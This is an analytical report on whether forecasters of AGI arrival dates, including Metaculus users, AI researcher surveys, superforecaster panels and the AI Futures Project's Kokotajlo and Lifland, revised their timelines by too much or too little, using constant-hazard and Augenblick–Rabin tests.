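Suppose that in January 2026 someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it comes, and gives a median date of January 2036. The yearly chance p satisfies (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p is about 6.7%. If a year passes without AGI or any other news, the yearly chance is still 6.7%, so the median is still ten years away and moves to January 2037.

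If the forecaster instead repeats "2036", nine years remain and the yearly chance rises to 7.4%. If they still answer "2036" in January 2031, it rises to 12.9%, nearly double the original figure.

This changes how to interpret the movement in Metaculus's strong AGI question after GPT-4. The "no news" column shows how late the previous date would have moved if the yearly chance had stayed constant.

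| Reading | Forecast date | "No news" date (own calculation) | Revision after allowing for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | – |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | July 2033 | about two years earlier |
| February 2026 | 2033 | August 2032 | about a year later or less |

The forecast date barely moved up to the start of 2025, which was thus a real shortening, and much of the move to a later date in 2026 came from the passage of time. Over the whole period, the "no news" date would have reached August 2034. Metaculus users gave 2033, so after allowing for the passage of time, they expected it slightly sooner than before, even though their date had moved later.

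The assumption of a constant yearly chance fits the first half of the forecast well. With a median seven years away, it implies a 25% chance within about 2.9 years, or by early 2029. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2029.

Forecasters with other beliefs should move their dates by different amounts. Someone sure that AGI will arrive between 2031 and 2033 has no reason to change the date during 2026, because they gave it no chance of arriving that year. Someone whose forecast has a long tail of late dates should move their median later by more than a year each year. In general, if the old forecast gave the event a probability q of happening in the past year, and it didn't happen, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of (1 + q)/2.

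Dates also have no fixed scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be normal for some rational forecaster. Repeated jumps between 0.01 and 0.99 would be bizarre for a probability but trivial for a quantity that might be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Median dates have the same problem, so the analyst needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was. In August 2026, the range from the 10% to the 90% date for the Automated Coder was a little over three years for Kokotajlo and 43 years for Lifland, so a two-year revision would be large for Kokotajlo but very small for Lifland.

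### Predictable updating and the replies to it

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applied the rule about revisions to people's reactions to new AI models. Carlsmith had noticed that people became much more worried after trying models such as GPT-4, even when they had expected models to improve. If that progress was predictable, they should have become worried earlier. The paper is about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to any probability.

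In 2021, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he soon more than doubled that estimate. He doubts that he had seen enough new evidence to justify the change, and blames a gap between abstract belief and gut feeling. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but trying the new ones still surprised him.

The rule allows revisions in a predictable direction. In one of his examples, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, the person will put the risk at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. The person's estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise to 50%, but the 20% chance of a larger fall, to 10%, balances this.

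A rational forecaster can give at most a 1/x chance that their probability for an event will later reach x times its current level. The chance that it doubles is therefore at most 50%, and the chance that it rises tenfold is at most 10%. A sceptic who gives research automation by 2030 a 2% chance should be at least 90% sure that their forecast will never reach 20%.

One commenter on the essay replied that forecasters can rationally revise in the same direction for years, and mentioned *Learning about the Long Run*, a 2024 paper by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson. They studied forecasts of interest rates and American GDP growth in which revisions predicted later errors. They showed that rational people would produce the same pattern if they did not know what process generated the data and that process was hard to learn.

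AI progress could easily be a process in which sensible forecasts keep moving in the same direction for years. In 2020, a sensible forecaster might have thought that rapid progress could continue or slow down. Each further year of rapid progress would have made a slowdown look less likely and moved the forecast date earlier. The revisions would cancel out on average across all the ways history might have gone, but forecasters have seen only one of them.

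The news may also have been harder to foresee than it now seems. Another commenter recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021, based on an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used for training doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so progress would soon have to slow down. The true doubling time was probably six to ten months, which left far more room for growth. People who expected a slowdown were relying on public evidence, some of which was wrong.

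A third reply is that the rule applies to one person forecasting one thing, not to a median whose forecasters keep changing, as on Metaculus in April 2022, or to a milestone whose definition shifts. Some milestones are never defined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. No one could therefore tell whether a later edition had changed the date or the meaning.

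These replies weaken the case that forecasters underreacted, but do not refute it. Forecasters can blame a run of news in one direction only if nobody could have done better with the same information. Steinhardt's 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark was far too low, but his forecast a year later was accurate, so at least one person had learned from the first error.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts' surveys have too few rounds for a test of repeated revisions. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. With a constant yearly chance of HLMI and no news, however, it would have slipped to 2067, so the 2022 forecast was about seven years earlier than expected. On the same assumptions, the date would have slipped from 2060 to 2061 by the 2023 survey, but researchers gave 2047, about 14 years earlier. Both comparisons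 are this report's own calculations.

Researchers therefore revised their HLMI forecasts twice in the same direction, and the second revision was about twice as large and came over a much shorter time. They may have been slow to absorb GPT-3 and its successors and then caught up. It is equally possible that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were much bigger news than anything in the previous six years. Few people answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2016, so the shift in its forecast date, first later and then earlier, is only weak evidence of overreaction.

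The better evidence that forecasters moved too little comes from their predictions about small tasks. In the summer of 2022, researchers predicted that five tasks were years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months. The techniques behind ChatGPT were largely public by then, and these researchers were the people best placed to know about them. But these errors don't show how the researchers revised their forecasts, so a poor starting estimate could explain them as well as a slow reaction could.

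By 2022, researchers' forecasts for language and programming probably reflected too little of the evidence. It is unclear whether forecasts of research automation moved too little or too much, because the AI-researcher question has only one well-measured revision, to a date about two decades earlier, and nobody knows how large that revision should have been. If the dates moved much earlier again in another survey round without comparable news, that would suggest that the 2023 respondents had not moved their forecasts far enough.

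### Metaculus

Metaculus's weak AGI question had the clearest swing in the record. Its forecast date moved from 2032 in November 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, then back to 2032 by late April 2022. The passage of time explains only about one year of the 15-year delay, and no evidence from 2021 seems strong enough to explain the rest.

The influx of new forecasters in April 2022 could explain much of the drop, even if every forecaster had been perfectly consistent, so the drop may not be the overreaction it looks like.

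The long fall in the forecast date on the strong question looks more like underreaction, but what happened after spring 2023 counts against that explanation. In the discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one person calculated that the date had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per year, or by 16 years per year if the line started in 2022. If users had been absorbing old evidence gradually, the fall should have continued for a while, but by the start of 2025 the date was only three months earlier. The time remaining until that date had shrunk by about two years, mostly because time had passed.

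To allow a rough version of the Augenblick–Rabin test, the last column converts each date into a probability of strong AGI before 2040, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Reading | Forecast date | Implied chance before 2040 (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| About March 2022 | mid-2057 | 30% |
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | 41% |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 49% |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 74% |
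| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 80% |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 73% |

The movement adds up to about 0.09, while uncertainty fell by only about 0.01. This counts as too much movement, even though the revisions went mostly in one direction, because the crowd went from fairly doubtful to fairly confident and ended up almost as uncertain as before.

The result is far from conclusive. Under the simple bound, this one series would need a movement of around 4 to rule out a rational forecaster. The six readings also miss any swings between them, and the longer tail of the real forecasts would change the later percentages. So the crowd probably overreacted on the weak question before mid-2022, even if its individual members did not, but it is not possible to say whether it moved too little or too much on the strong question. Both questions are only proxies for research automation.

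### Superforecasters and expert panels

Hardly any repeated forecasts about AI are available from superforecasters. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has published results for one repeated question, on AI's impact by 2040, and one revision cannot show whether the next will be in the same direction.

Samotsvety's revision is no more informative. Its probability of AGI by about 2042 rose from 32% to roughly 50% between September 2022 and January 2023. Under the 1/x limit, a rational forecaster at 32% could see up to a 64% chance of one day reaching 50% (own calculation), so a rise of that size is not suspicious, although four months is quick.

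Benchmark forecasts provide better evidence. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind had greatly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, and the results were public by June 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) opened. The XPT's superforecasters had four months to read about the earlier miss and adjust, yet they gave less than a 10% chance to each of the scores later reached on the same two benchmarks. In late 2025, LEAP's panel also underestimated performance on a programming benchmark.

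The errors recurred in the same direction, on some of the same benchmarks, after the first results were public, as they would if forecasters were underreacting. But the forecasts came from different people answering different questions, and a few bad results could be bad luck. Forecasters do not seem to be cautious in general, since Augenblick and Rabin found that geopolitical forecasters moved slightly too much, and XPT participants were too optimistic about climate technology.

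Tested forecasters have therefore probably underreacted to evidence about AI's near-term abilities. It is much less certain that they also underreacted in their dates for general AI. A forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that research automation depends on something else. LEAP first asked its panel for an AGI date in its spring 2026 survey, so repeating the question would give the first direct measurement of how the panel's dates change.

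### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the longest records among individual forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
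| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are approximate. Kokotajlo's first two come from his probabilities for 2040, and the November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" instead of AGI.

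Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16 (own calculation). Since a median date tends to drift later without news, the run is a little more surprising than that.

His reasons also suggest that he underreacted. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who worked on AI safety were biased towards them. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median from 2060 to 2050. He later moved it again because progress was faster than he had expected, and once more in mid-2024, partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Those people had held such views for years, so he may have been slow to give their views weight. But much of the news in those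 years did support them.

Kokotajlo made most of his revision by the end of 2020, before ChatGPT or GPT-4. From December 2022 to January 2025 he kept his forecast at 2027, so his implied yearly chance of AGI rose from about 14% to 24% (own calculation). In 2025 he moved the forecast to the end of 2030, which reversed that rise. His forecast had slipped by about three and a half years since December 2022, roughly what a constant yearly chance and no news would have produced over those three years.

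In April 2026 both men moved their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier, and in November Lifland and colleagues gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. One reversal, from later dates in 2025 to earlier ones in 2026, is weak evidence that forecasters moved too much. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational forecaster at 20% can expect at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%, or 58% for both. The chance of repeating this cycle falls below half a percent only after ten cycles.

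Part of the swing also came from the group rebuilding its model in late 2025 rather than from events in AI. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 in April 2026 to November 2027 in August, but some of that change may come from the new condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Other forecasters changed direction at the same times. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, most of the people it tracked moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Metaculus users, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the group who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. These shifts suggest that forecasters were responding to the same evidence or to each other. If they overreacted to a disappointing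 2025, they did so together, so their agreement is weak evidence that they moved by the right amount.

Lifland probably underreacted up to early 2025, while Kokotajlo's record shows no consistent bias in either direction. The group's November 2026 revision is the hardest to judge. METR's report was so unlikely under the group's model that the group had good reason to distrust the model and make a large revision, but that revision rests largely on one uncertain estimate for one company. If further evidence confirms the estimate, the group will have been too slow to revise before November. If the estimate proves too high and the group pushes its dates back by years in 2027, the November revision will look like an overreaction.
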